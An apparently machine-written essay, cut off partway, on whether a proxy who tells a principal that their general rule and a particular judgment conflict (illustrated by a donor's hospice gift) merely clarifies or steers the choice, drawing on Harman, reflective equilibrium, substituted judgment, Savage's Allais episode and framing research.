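# Telling someone that their principle and their judgment conflict: neutral clarification or influence

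## When a person's principle and their judgment of a case disagree

People often let someone else decide for them. A patient may name a relative to make medical choices, and a donor may hand an agent a yearly sum to give away. The person being decided for is the *principal*, and the human or computer system that decides is the *proxy*. Proxies work from what their principals have told them, which is not always consistent. A principal's general rule can contradict their judgment about a particular case. The proxy can settle the matter alone or ask the principal, which means telling them that the two disagree. Telling them may simply clarify their situation, but it may also push them toward one answer.

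Ana gives away 10,000 euros a year through an agent. She has a *principle*, a general rule she endorses for many cases, that each euro should go where it does the most good. She also has a *verdict*, a considered judgment about one case, that 2,000 euros should go to the hospice that cared for her father. Her agent compares the options and finds that the 2,000 euros would do more good in a malaria programme. Ana has a *principle–verdict conflict*, because her principle rules out the hospice gift and her verdict supports it. She is sincere about both and has not noticed that they conflict.

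### Five resolutions

Ana's *resolution* of the conflict is what she does about it. Five resolutions are open to her, and they differ both in what she believes afterwards and in where the money goes. The last column of the table covers a later case, in which her old school asks for 500 euros that would also do more good elsewhere.

| Resolution | What Ana then holds | This year's 10,000 euros | The school's request |
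|---|---|---|---|
| Change the verdict | Every euro goes where it does the most good, and the hospice is no different | All to wherever they do the most good | Refuse |
| Change the principle | A new general rule, such as "first repay the places that helped my family, then do the most good" | 2,000 to the hospice, 8,000 where they do the most good | Probably accept |
| Add an exception | The old rule, except for the hospice | 2,000 to the hospice, 8,000 by the rule | Refuse |
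| Deny the conflict | Both commitments as before, because on a closer look they never collided | 2,000 to the hospice, 8,000 by the rule | Depends on why they never collided |
| Leave both standing | Both commitments, in the knowledge that they disagree | 8,000 by the rule, 2,000 still to settle | Still to settle |

Under three of the five options, Ana pays the hospice this year. Those three lead to different actions only when the school writes, so an agent who knows only about the payment cannot tell which of them she has adopted. The distinction between an exception and a new principle is also less sharp than it looks in the table. If Ana explains why the hospice is special ("they looked after my father when I couldn't"), her reason will probably cover other cases too, and the exception starts to turn into a rule.

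Ana might deny the conflict in two ways. She might dispute the agent's finding and argue that the hospice is where 2,000 euros do the most good. Or she might say that the gift was never charity but a family debt, and that her rule was only ever about charity. *Deciding for Others* (Lawrence, 2009) discusses a close parallel in medicine. Mr. Abbot, a fictional patient with dementia, left written instructions not to resuscitate him once he no longer recognises his family. He has pneumonia and may need a breathing tube, which his children want him to have. Lawrence points out that inserting the tube may not count as resuscitation, since many hospitals record the two refusals separately. If it doesn't count, the instructions and the children's wish are compatible. A reading like that can be a real discovery about what somebody meant or a convenient way to avoid a hard choice, and it is hard for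 an outsider to tell which.

### Why logic leaves the choice open

Ana's conflict comes down to three statements:

- **P.** Each of the 10,000 euros should go where it does the most good.
- **F.** 2,000 of those euros would do more good somewhere other than the hospice.
- **V.** 2,000 of those euros should go to the hospice.

Any two of P, F and V can be true together, but all three cannot. P and F imply that V is false, which is the argument for moving the gift. V and F imply that P is false, which is the argument for changing the rule or adding an exception. P and V imply that F is false, in which case there was no conflict. All three arguments are valid, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

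The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), distinguished implication from reasoning. Implication is a relation between statements, while reasoning, as he uses the word, is a procedure for revising one's beliefs, which can mean dropping beliefs as well as adding them. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, need not go on to believe q. If q is absurd, the sensible course is to give up one of the two premises. Harman developed this position in his book *Change in View* (1986). Applied to Ana, it means that the inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but not which belief she should give up.

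He also defends the fifth resolution, which can look like a failure to decide. A person who discovers an inconsistency may see no easy way to fix it and may lack the time or ability to find the best one. Harman thinks such a person should, at least sometimes, "acquiesce in the contradiction" and keep it from affecting the rest of their thinking.

Harman does offer some guidance on revision. One should not change one's view without a positive reason, and should keep any change small and aim for beliefs that hang together. It is hard to see this deciding Ana's case, because the size of a change depends on what else she would have to revise, and an agent mostly cannot see that. If one counts commitments, giving up the hospice gift looks like the smaller change, since it removes a single verdict and keeps a rule that governs all her giving. But the verdict may be connected to many of her other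 views, such as what she thinks she owes her father or why she still sends money to an old neighbour.

Harman was writing about beliefs, and he set plans and desires aside. Ana's commitments are partly plans. She can believe three incompatible statements for years, but she cannot spend the same 2,000 euros twice. Even if she keeps both commitments, somebody still has to decide where to send the money.

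Not everyone accepts Harman's separation of logic from reasoning. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, reports attempts by John MacFarlane and Hartry Field to restore the traditional view that logic has authority over how people reason. The outcome makes little difference to Ana's case, because even if logic does forbid her to accept P, F and V together, she would comply by dropping any one of them.

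### Revision in both directions

Moral philosophers have a method for resolving such conflicts, which Nelson Goodman first described for rules of inference. Stephen Stich, who rejects the approach, summarises it as bringing judgments about particular inferences and general principles of inference into accord with one another. John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the "mutual adjustment of principles and judgments" in the light of argument and theory. When the two clash, a person can amend the principle to suit the case or "bite the bullet" and change the verdict. Rawls treated even his firmest convictions, such as those against religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points".

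The method's first step might remove one side of a conflict before any adjusting starts. Rawls admitted only *considered judgments*, those that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. If Ana settled on the hospice gift in the week of the funeral, her verdict might fail this test. If she has renewed it every spring for six years, it probably passes. Her rule has to pass the same test. Rawls held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, so the rule may be a conviction rather than just a summary of what Ana thinks about particular cases. She ought to revise a summary that misdescribes those judgments, but she need not revise a conviction just because it conflicts with one of them.

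Philosophers disagree about how far the adjusting may go. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to their initial judgments and makes only minor corrections, which would tend to favour the hospice. Rawls and most of his successors prefer the *wide* kind, in which a person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society, and may give up any judgment as a result. Catherine Elgin would still give a person's starting commitments a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person abandons most of them. Elgin's presumption does little to help Ana choose between her rule and her verdict, because she started with both.

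No version of reflective equilibrium has a rule for whether to revise the principle or the judgment when the two conflict. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, sets out the narrow method in numbered steps and says to revise one of the conflicting elements. Another reference entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that the person decides case by case, according to what seems most likely to be correct after due consideration.

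So the choice depends on how things seem to Ana when she thinks them over, and that may depend on what somebody has just shown her. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that a person who "is presented with an intuitively appealing sense of justice" may well revise his judgments to conform to its principles. Rawls had philosophical theories in mind, not an agent's note about a charity payment, but in his example, being presented with a principle prompts the person to revise his judgments.

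How people respond when their principle and their judgment conflict is an empirical question. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* reports that Harman saw a need for data on how people resolve inconsistency.

### What the agent can do

The agent has three options for the 2,000-euro payment: follow the principle and send it to the malaria programme, follow the verdict and send it to the hospice, or ask Ana, which would take some of her time and attention.

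An agent who silently follows either Ana's rule or her verdict is still intervening in her decision. Following the rule overrides her verdict, at least where the money is concerned, and she may find out only when the hospice doesn't send its usual letter of thanks. Following the verdict makes an exception to her rule, and she may never find out.

If the agent wants to decide without asking, the obvious guide is the *substituted-judgment standard*, under which a proxy should decide as the person would have. Doctors and courts now apply it mostly to patients who can no longer choose for themselves, but *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces it to English property cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815). Before then, English courts could spend an incapacitated person's property only for that person's benefit, even if the person would clearly have wanted to help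 a relative in need. The new standard let judges consider what the person would have wanted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the usual order of standards in modern medical ethics: first any instructions the patient left, then substituted judgment, and the patient's best interests only when there is too little evidence for substituted judgment. This order doesn't help Ana's agent much, because the instructions Ana left conflict.

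Substituted judgment then requires the agent to imagine Ana deciding. Broström (2007) argues in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* that the usual formula is incomplete because it doesn't specify which beliefs, values, commitments, emotions and mood the proxy should imagine. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) conclude more bluntly in *What the patient would have decided* that the standard is "indeterminate in content" and offers the proxy little or no guidance. For example, Ana would probably follow the rule if she were comparing charities at her desk in January, but she would probably pay the hospice if she were deciding on the anniversary of her father's death.

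Broström considers several ways to complete the formula. The proxy might imagine the person as they last were when able to decide, as they characteristically are, or as they would be under favourable conditions, with full information and time to think. The first two don't resolve Ana's conflict, because she held both commitments the last time anyone spoke to her, and holding both is characteristic of her. The third only restates the problem, because the agent does not know what Ana would conclude after thinking it over, if there is a settled answer to that.

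Phillips and Wendler propose a different reading, on which the proxy should promote the life that the person valued for themselves. Their example is an unconscious patient who always refused needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. The proxy has a strong reason to refuse for her if she refused because of a religious view about the sanctity of the body, but not if she refused out of a fear that she regretted and thought baseless. This reading is better than imagining what the person would choose, because it considers her attitude to her own commitments. If Ana regarded the hospice gift as a weakness she wished she could get over, the agent could follow the rule with a clear conscience. But Ana endorses both the gift and the rule. Phillips and Wendler accept that several options can be equally consistent with the life a person valued, in which case no single choice is correct.

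The agent also cannot side with whichever commitment is newer, because Ana holds her principle and her verdict on the same day. Phillips and Wendler would favor the newer commitment when advance directives conflict, and much of the philosophical literature on surrogates concerns similar conflicts between an earlier self and a later one.

She has an advantage over most of the people in that literature because she can say what she meant. Broström remarks that when competent people leave unclear instructions, others can normally ask them what they meant. Lawrence describes a real case in which others took a nursing-home resident's living will to mean that he had refused resuscitation. When he went to hospital with a gastrointestinal bleed, he told the doctors that this was wrong and that he wanted "the chance to be treated" if his condition was treatable.

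### Two true messages

Suppose, then, that Ana's agent asks. Showing her the rule and the list of gifts side by side might not be enough, as she has seen both before without noticing anything. The agent has to *name the conflict*, that is, tell her that the two disagree. One short message would be:

"Your hospice gift breaks your rule. Shall I move it?"

Another would be:

"Your rule would end your hospice gift. Shall I change the rule?"

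Both messages are true and report the same conflict. Ana changes her verdict if she replies "yes" to the first, which presents the gift as out of place, but changes her principle if she replies "yes" to the second, which presents the rule as out of place. Neither message mentions that she could make an exception, that her principle and verdict may not really conflict, or that she could leave things as they are. Would Ana's 2,000 euros end up in the same place whichever message she received? If not, did the agent clarify what she thinks or influence it?

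## What "neutral" could mean

Ana's agent might defend both messages as neutral. "Neutral" can mean at least four things here, and the messages fit some of these meanings better than others.

A message is *neutral in content* if it is true and recommends nothing. Both messages narrowly meet this definition. The hospice gift does break the rule, if the agent is right about the malaria programme, and "Shall I move it?" is a question, not advice. A strict judge might object that "breaks" makes the gift sound like an offence, or that people often phrase suggestions as questions.

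An agent has *neutrality of aim* if he or she doesn't care which way Ana decides. The wording of the message doesn't show whether an agent has it, because an agent who would be happy with any answer could send either message, and so could one who earns a commission from the malaria programme. An agent with no view about hospices or malaria may still want a single consistent instruction because it makes next year's payments simpler. That agent is neutral between the rule and the gift, but not between resolving the conflict and leaving it alone.

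A message is *neutral in procedure* if it makes every resolution equally easy to choose. Both messages fail this test, because Ana can accept the resolution each one offers by saying "yes", but would have to write a sentence to explain an exception. The effect of "no" is less clear. A "no" to "Shall I move it?" keeps the hospice payment without settling what happens to the rule, while a "no" to "Shall I change the rule?" seems to end the payment.

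The agent could fix the procedure with a longer message:

"Your rule and your hospice gift conflict. You could move the gift, change the rule, make the hospice an exception, tell me they don't conflict, or leave both as they are for now. You can answer with one word: move, change, except, deny or leave."

If the agent shuffles the options for each client and has no stake in the answer, this message is neutral in content, aim and procedure. But it is *neutral in effect* only if Ana resolves the conflict as she would have without it. Suppose years of teasing about being inconsistent have made Ana give way whenever somebody tells her that two of her views conflict. She replies "move", which she would not have done if she had noticed the conflict herself. Her brother has the same rule, makes the same gift and gets the same message, but he replies "except", as he would have anyway. The message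 was neutral in effect for him but not for her, so nobody could have established its effect from the message and the agent's motives alone.

### Where her resolution would have been

Whether a message is neutral in effect depends on the baseline it is compared with, and it is not obvious what that should be. If the agent had said nothing, Ana would not have noticed or resolved the conflict. Compared with silence, then, any message that leads her to resolve it is not neutral, however careful it is. Another possible baseline is what she would have done if she had noticed the conflict herself, but that may depend on when she noticed it.

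The best candidate is her *reflective resolution*, the resolution, if any, that she would reach by thinking the conflict over without the agent's prompting. Psychologists and economists disagree about how often people have such an answer before they are asked. On the *latent-preference* view, people have stable preferences even though their answers are sometimes erratic, and a good question reveals them. On the *constructed-preference* view, people often form a preference while answering.

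### Savage corrects himself

The best evidence for the latent view comes from Leonard Savage, who presented a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. During a lunch break, the economist Maurice Allais, a critic of the theory, asked him to make two hypothetical choices. Savage described the episode in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs his thinking step by step.

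In the version Savage published, one choice was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The other was between an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4). Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and expected many of his readers to agree.

Those preferences contradict one of his own axioms. The contradiction is easiest to see if each gamble is a lottery with 100 tickets:

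| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so they give him no reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. The axiom therefore requires him to pair Gamble 1 with Gamble 3, or Gamble 2 with Gamble 4. Savage found that he would take the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error".

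Like Ana, Savage had a principle and a verdict that contradicted it. He gave up the verdict, though the man who exposed the conflict would presumably have preferred that he give up the principle. Savage held that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory must decide by reflection, case by case, whether to keep a first impression or accept what the theory implies. He described the change in his own preference as correcting a mistake, which suggests that he thought the new preference was the one he should have had at lunch.

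Other researchers have generalised from this kind of experience. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistencies in their preferences once they notice them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein advocate "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that steer people's decisions. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which roughly means by what people would choose with full attention, information and self-control. If people do have such underlying preferences, an agent could point out an inconsistency and trust the principal to return to what she wanted all along.

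Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage's reasoning was coherent, but deny that it supports this picture. They find no error in his initial preference for Gamble 4. He had not miscalculated or given in to temptation, and the amounts and probabilities were in front of him in plain numbers. The ticket table changed how he looked at the gambles. The original description of Gambles 3 and 4 leads people to compare an 89% with a 90% chance of getting nothing, which feels like hardly any difference. The table draws attention to the difference between no risk and a small one. Savage, who had built his theory on tables like it, approved of the table. On their account, he endorsed his new preference because he approved of the frame in which he had formed it, and other people may not share that approval.

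Savage's own illustration has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage says the man realises he has made an error, but does not explain why the mistake was to compare the radio's price with the car's. A salesman could as easily tell the man that he was being stingy when he imagined already owning the car.

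The reconstruction also casts doubt on whether Savage reasoned his way out of the old preference. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that reasoning can give a person a new attitude but cannot remove an old one. On this account, Savage reasoned his way to preferring Gamble 3 and for a time held both preferences. An automatic process then removed the preference for Gamble 4, and he noticed that it had gone. He reported something similar about sets of three preferences that run in a circle. When he contemplates them side by side, he finds that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The first half of that remark fits the latent view, on which the stray preference was never really his, but "not any more" suggests that he had it until he looked. He still felt "an intuitive attraction" to the old choice when he wrote the book.

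In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the wider practice of treating departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this practice implicitly treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Harman's point that an inconsistency doesn't show what to correct is also a problem for the practice. If someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, at least one of those preferences must change to make the ranking consistent, but deciding which one requires evidence that something went wrong in forming it. Ana's agent has no such evidence about either her rule or her gift.

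*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person arrived at them. That may answer the objection that purification rests on bad psychology, but it would not tell the agent what to do with the 2,000 euros, because Ana could make her attitudes fit together in more than one way.

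### Answers formed in the asking

The constructed view starts from experiments in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked. Slovic opens *The Construction of Preference* with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence about preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

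Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and the riskier had a 2/12 chance of winning 79. People chose between the two, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit findings like this and designed their experiments around thirteen possible objections, but the conflict between choices and prices persisted.

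The gap can be much larger. When respondents chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in a number that made the two equally attractive. Researchers can infer from that number which programme each person would choose, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. It is hard to say which programme these people "really" preferred.

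These results don't show that people never know what they want. Slovic applies the constructed view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He also reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ana has none of those conditions, though her gift and her rule are both familiar to her. But she has never had to form a view about which of them should yield.

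Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take a middle position that fits Ana well. They think people construct specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". Ana's gratitude to the hospice and her wish to do good could both be stable even though she has not yet ranked them. The agent's message would then be one of the cues she uses to rank them.

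Defenders of stable values can point to *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, in which Mellers, Weber and colleagues compared how people chose between apartments with how they rated them. Preferences reversed between the two tasks, but the researchers could explain this while holding the underlying values constant, by assuming that people changed their strategies or the weight they gave each attribute. But Ana's conflict is about how much weight her rule and her gift deserve, and this explanation allows such weights to change.

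If Ana has not yet formed an answer, the agent's question may help form it. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) describes three ways questions can distort the views of people who are unsure what they want. A question can confuse them, hint at the "correct" response, or suggest that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. Ana's two short messages risk hinting. The five-option message avoids that but could still make her views seem clearer than they are. Many donors who say that their money should do the most good have never considered whether they mean every euro. Telling such a donor "your rule and your gift disagree" makes the rule stricter than it was and may create the conflict it describes.

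Some researchers conclude that the questioner should stop aspiring to neutrality. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted designers of surveys that ask people to put a price on things like wetlands to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that a doctor who explains the options and asks the patient to choose is helping to construct the patient's preference. He thought the doctor should do so consciously but without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple guidelines for managing this.

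### The wording gap

Where there is no reflective resolution, an agent cannot preserve it, and where there is one, the agent usually can't observe it. But there is a way to detect some influence without knowing what anybody would have decided unprompted. The *wording gap* compares two ways of putting the same conflict:

**Wording gap = P(principle kept, wording A) − P(principle kept, wording B)**

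P stands for probability. Here, a person keeps the principle if they apply it to the case and change their verdict. The wording gap, like the four senses of neutrality, is original to this report and is not an established measure. The figures below are fictional.

Suppose we randomly assign 200 donors in Ana's position to two groups of 100. One group gets the short message that offers to move the gift (wording A), and the other gets the one that offers to change the rule (wording B). Both groups have the same facts. If 60 donors keep the principle under A and 40 do under B, the wording gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

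Let b be the share who would have kept the principle unprompted. If both wordings were neutral in effect, both groups would match b, apart from chance, and the gap would be zero. It isn't, so at least one wording moved people. Nobody needs to know b to draw this conclusion, because it cancels out of the comparison:

| Would have kept the principle unprompted | Shift under A | Shift under B |
|---|---|---|
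| 20 of 100 | +40 | +20 |
| 40 of 100 | +20 | 0 |
| 50 of 100 | +10 | −10 |
| 60 of 100 | 0 | −20 |

The two shifts always differ by 20 donors, so at least one wording must have shifted 10 or more, but we can't tell from the gap which one. If donors had no prior answer, b does not exist, but the gap still shows influence, because some donors would have resolved the conflict differently if the agent had sent the other message.

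Chance can also produce a gap. With 100 donors in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes zero. With the same percentages but only 20 donors in each group, the interval would include zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

A gap of zero proves much less, because both wordings may push the same way. Suppose that, unprompted, 30 of every 100 donors would have moved the gift, 30 would have changed the rule or made an exception, and 40 would have left both commitments unchanged. Both messages describe the conflict as something wrong and include an offer to fix it. With either one, 50 donors move the gift, 50 change the rule or make an exception, and none leave both commitments unchanged. The wording gap is zero, but the messages have led 40 donors to resolve a conflict they would otherwise have left alone.

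The measure also misses differences among the people who don't keep the principle. Suppose 40 donors move the gift under each wording. Under A, 40 make an exception and 20 change the rule, while under B, 10 make an exception and 50 change the rule. The gap is again zero, but 30 more donors in B have given up their old rule, which will matter when the school asks for its 500 euros. To detect this difference, an agent would have to count all five resolutions.

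A third group would help to detect a shared push toward consistency. The agent could show these donors their rule and their list of gifts side by side without saying that the two conflict. If more of them kept both commitments, that would be some evidence that naming the conflict pushes people to resolve it. The evidence would not be conclusive, because some of these donors would keep both only because they had not noticed the conflict.

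## How naming a conflict can push toward one resolution

A wording gap shows that a message influenced people, but not how. Ana's agent could influence her in at least five ways, some of them unintentional. The agent chooses which conflict to raise. Ana may read the message as advice, or feel that a sensible person would resolve the conflict. The wording can make one of her commitments look like the standard and the other like a departure from it. And if she has to explain her choice, she may favour whichever option is easiest to explain.

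The evidence for these five channels is mostly indirect. Researchers in the experiments below hardly ever told participants that their principle and their judgment conflicted. The experiments involved runaway boxcars, organ-donor rules, student essays and strawberry jam, so applying their results to Ana requires inference. Studies that did confront people with such a conflict, in choices about risk and in moral cases, are better evidence.

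### Picking the conflict

Most people's instructions contain more than one inconsistency, so an agent who raises one passes over others. Ana's rule conflicts with the hospice gift, but it also has consequences she has never considered, such as requiring her to drop a clinic halfway through its patients' treatment if a slightly better programme came up. If the agent raises the hospice conflict, the rule looks sensible and the gift looks sentimental. Raising the clinic instead makes the rule look callous, and Ana may want to rewrite it before the hospice comes up.

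The number of conflicts the agent mentions could also matter. One gift that breaks a rule looks like a lapse, but ten suggest that the donor never held the rule, or never meant it to cover every euro. If a client has made ten such gifts, the agent could create either impression by choosing how many to list.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. The study used the trolley problem, a family of hypothetical cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody acts at the cost of one life. In Switch, the person acting diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, they shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, they pull a lever that drops somebody into its path.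 Each participant judged Switch and was randomly assigned to judge either Push or Drop as well. Later, participants said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them.

The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, because in both cases the death is the means. Yet among 845 people with graduate degrees in other subjects, 60% of those who had seen Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Most people think shoving a man is worse than pulling a lever, so those who saw Push had a stronger reaction to explain, and some apparently used the doctrine to explain it. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

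So the choice of example can shift what people say they believe in general. But participants in the study weren't told that their views conflicted, and the shift was ten percentage points on a question most had probably never considered. Ana has lived by her rule for years, so she may be less likely to change her mind. If she does, which way she changes it will depend on the example the agent picked.

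### Advice that nobody gave

When someone raises a matter, listeners usually wonder why. The philosopher Paul Grice used the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without stating it, and argued that listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to be relevant and helpful. Suppose the agent has paid the hospice every spring without comment and now writes that the gift breaks Ana's rule. She can reasonably conclude that the agent thinks she should do something about it. If the agent also asks "Shall I move it?", she can conclude that it thinks she should move the gift.

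Two statements of the same fact can suggest different things to a listener. Shops can describe the same minced beef as "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people rate it more highly under the first label. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in which people aren't making a mistake. A listener who hears "75% lean" infers that beef is usually less lean than that, while one who hears "25% fat" infers that it is usually less fatty.

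*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they must be true or false together. They are *information equivalent* only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. The two messages to Ana report the same conflict, but they are not information equivalent. From "Your hospice gift breaks your rule" she can infer that the agent takes the rule as given, and from "Your rule would end your hospice gift" that the agent takes the gift as given. If the agent knows a great deal about charities, following the hint could be quite rational, but the agent's view would still have influenced her.

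Some of the best-known evidence concerns defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. People tend to stay with them. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that this is partly because people take a default as a recommendation from the policymakers who chose it. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 people in the United States, added a condition in which the policymakers set no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes.

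That last finding is a problem for the agent's longer message, which lists five options and favours none. Ana may still search it for an opinion, and she could start from the fact that the agent wrote to her at all. The agent could add "I have no view on this". Speakers can normally cancel an implicature by denying it, but Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, takes seriously the possibility that what a frame conveys is part of the meaning of the words. If so, a disclaimer might not cancel what the frame conveys, and the agent would have to choose different words.

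Inference probably doesn't explain every effect of wording. Participants in the 2015 study also read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded as people saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were worded as deaths. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the switch reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the same words should then have the same effect on people who have just answered a similar question with the opposite wording, but those people's answers were closer to an even split.

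Implied advice can also backfire. Krijnen (2018) argues that when people notice that someone has designed a choice for them, they consider the designer's beliefs and intentions, as well as how others will interpret their decision, and may end up doing the opposite of what the designer wanted. Ana might suspect that the agent earns a commission from the malaria programme, or picture the hospice's staff hearing that she had stopped paying. Either thought could make her keep the gift because the message seemed to recommend moving it.

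### Treating the conflict as a fault

Even gentler wording than "breaks", such as "these two don't fit together", presents the conflict as a problem. Ana may feel that she has to do something about it, which would make her less likely to leave both commitments as they are. She may also be tempted to deny the conflict, since that removes the problem without giving up the rule or the gift.

The usual explanation for this feeling is the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* (1957). On this theory, people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to relieve the discomfort. The theory doesn't specify which thought they will change. In the standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion and then report what they think. They can't unwrite the essay, so the easiest way to restore consistency is to change their opinion. Ana can't take back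 her past payments to the hospice, so by the same reasoning she would feel pressure to loosen the rule.

A different procedure, *induced hypocrisy*, pushes the other way. Researchers get people to speak up for a standard, such as saving water, and then remind them of times they fell short of it. People can still change their future behaviour, and the researchers hope they will bring it into line with the standard. Ana can still change her next payment too. If the agent reminds her how firmly she once argued for her rule and then mentions the hospice, it is using much the same procedure, and she would be more likely to move the gift. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, pooled the studies and found several unsettled questions about the psychological processes.

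The essay experiment did poorly in a large test, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). The replication was based on a 1983 experiment with only ten students in each group, all of whom opposed an alcohol ban on campus. Those who freely agreed to argue for the ban changed their attitudes more than those who had no choice, and the difference was several times larger than is typical in social psychology. The replication had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that they could refuse, some were instructed to write one, and some wrote about a neutral topic. If dissonance changes attitudes, those who were free to refuse should change most, because they can't blame the instruction.

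They did not differ significantly from the people who wrote on instruction. Both groups together did differ in attitude from those who wrote the neutral essay, but this could have happened without any discomfort, because anybody who spends several minutes inventing arguments for a position may come to find it more plausible. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside psychology, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing.

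The pressure to be consistent is probably the first explanation most people would give for Ana's "yes", but its best-known laboratory demonstration is weak. The failed replication tested only one way of producing dissonance, so it doesn't show that people are happy to be inconsistent. Ana's situation is also different, since nobody has asked her to argue for something she rejects.

### What comes first, and what counts as the standard

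Ana's first message treats her rule as the standard, while her second treats the gift as the thing to protect. No experiment among those discussed here varied the grammar of a conflict like this, but several used a rough substitute, varying the order in which people saw two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. Respondents who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch about equally bad. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it, but about half of them still rated Push differently. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists other studies in which people judged Switch more harshly after a case like Push.

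Most people's verdict on Push is firm, and when Push came first, their verdict on Switch moved towards it. Their verdict on Switch is less firm, and putting Switch first had much less effect on their verdict on Push. If Ana is as firm about the hospice as most people are about Push, an agent who mentions her rule first might have little effect, while one who mentions the hospice first might lead her to loosen the rule.

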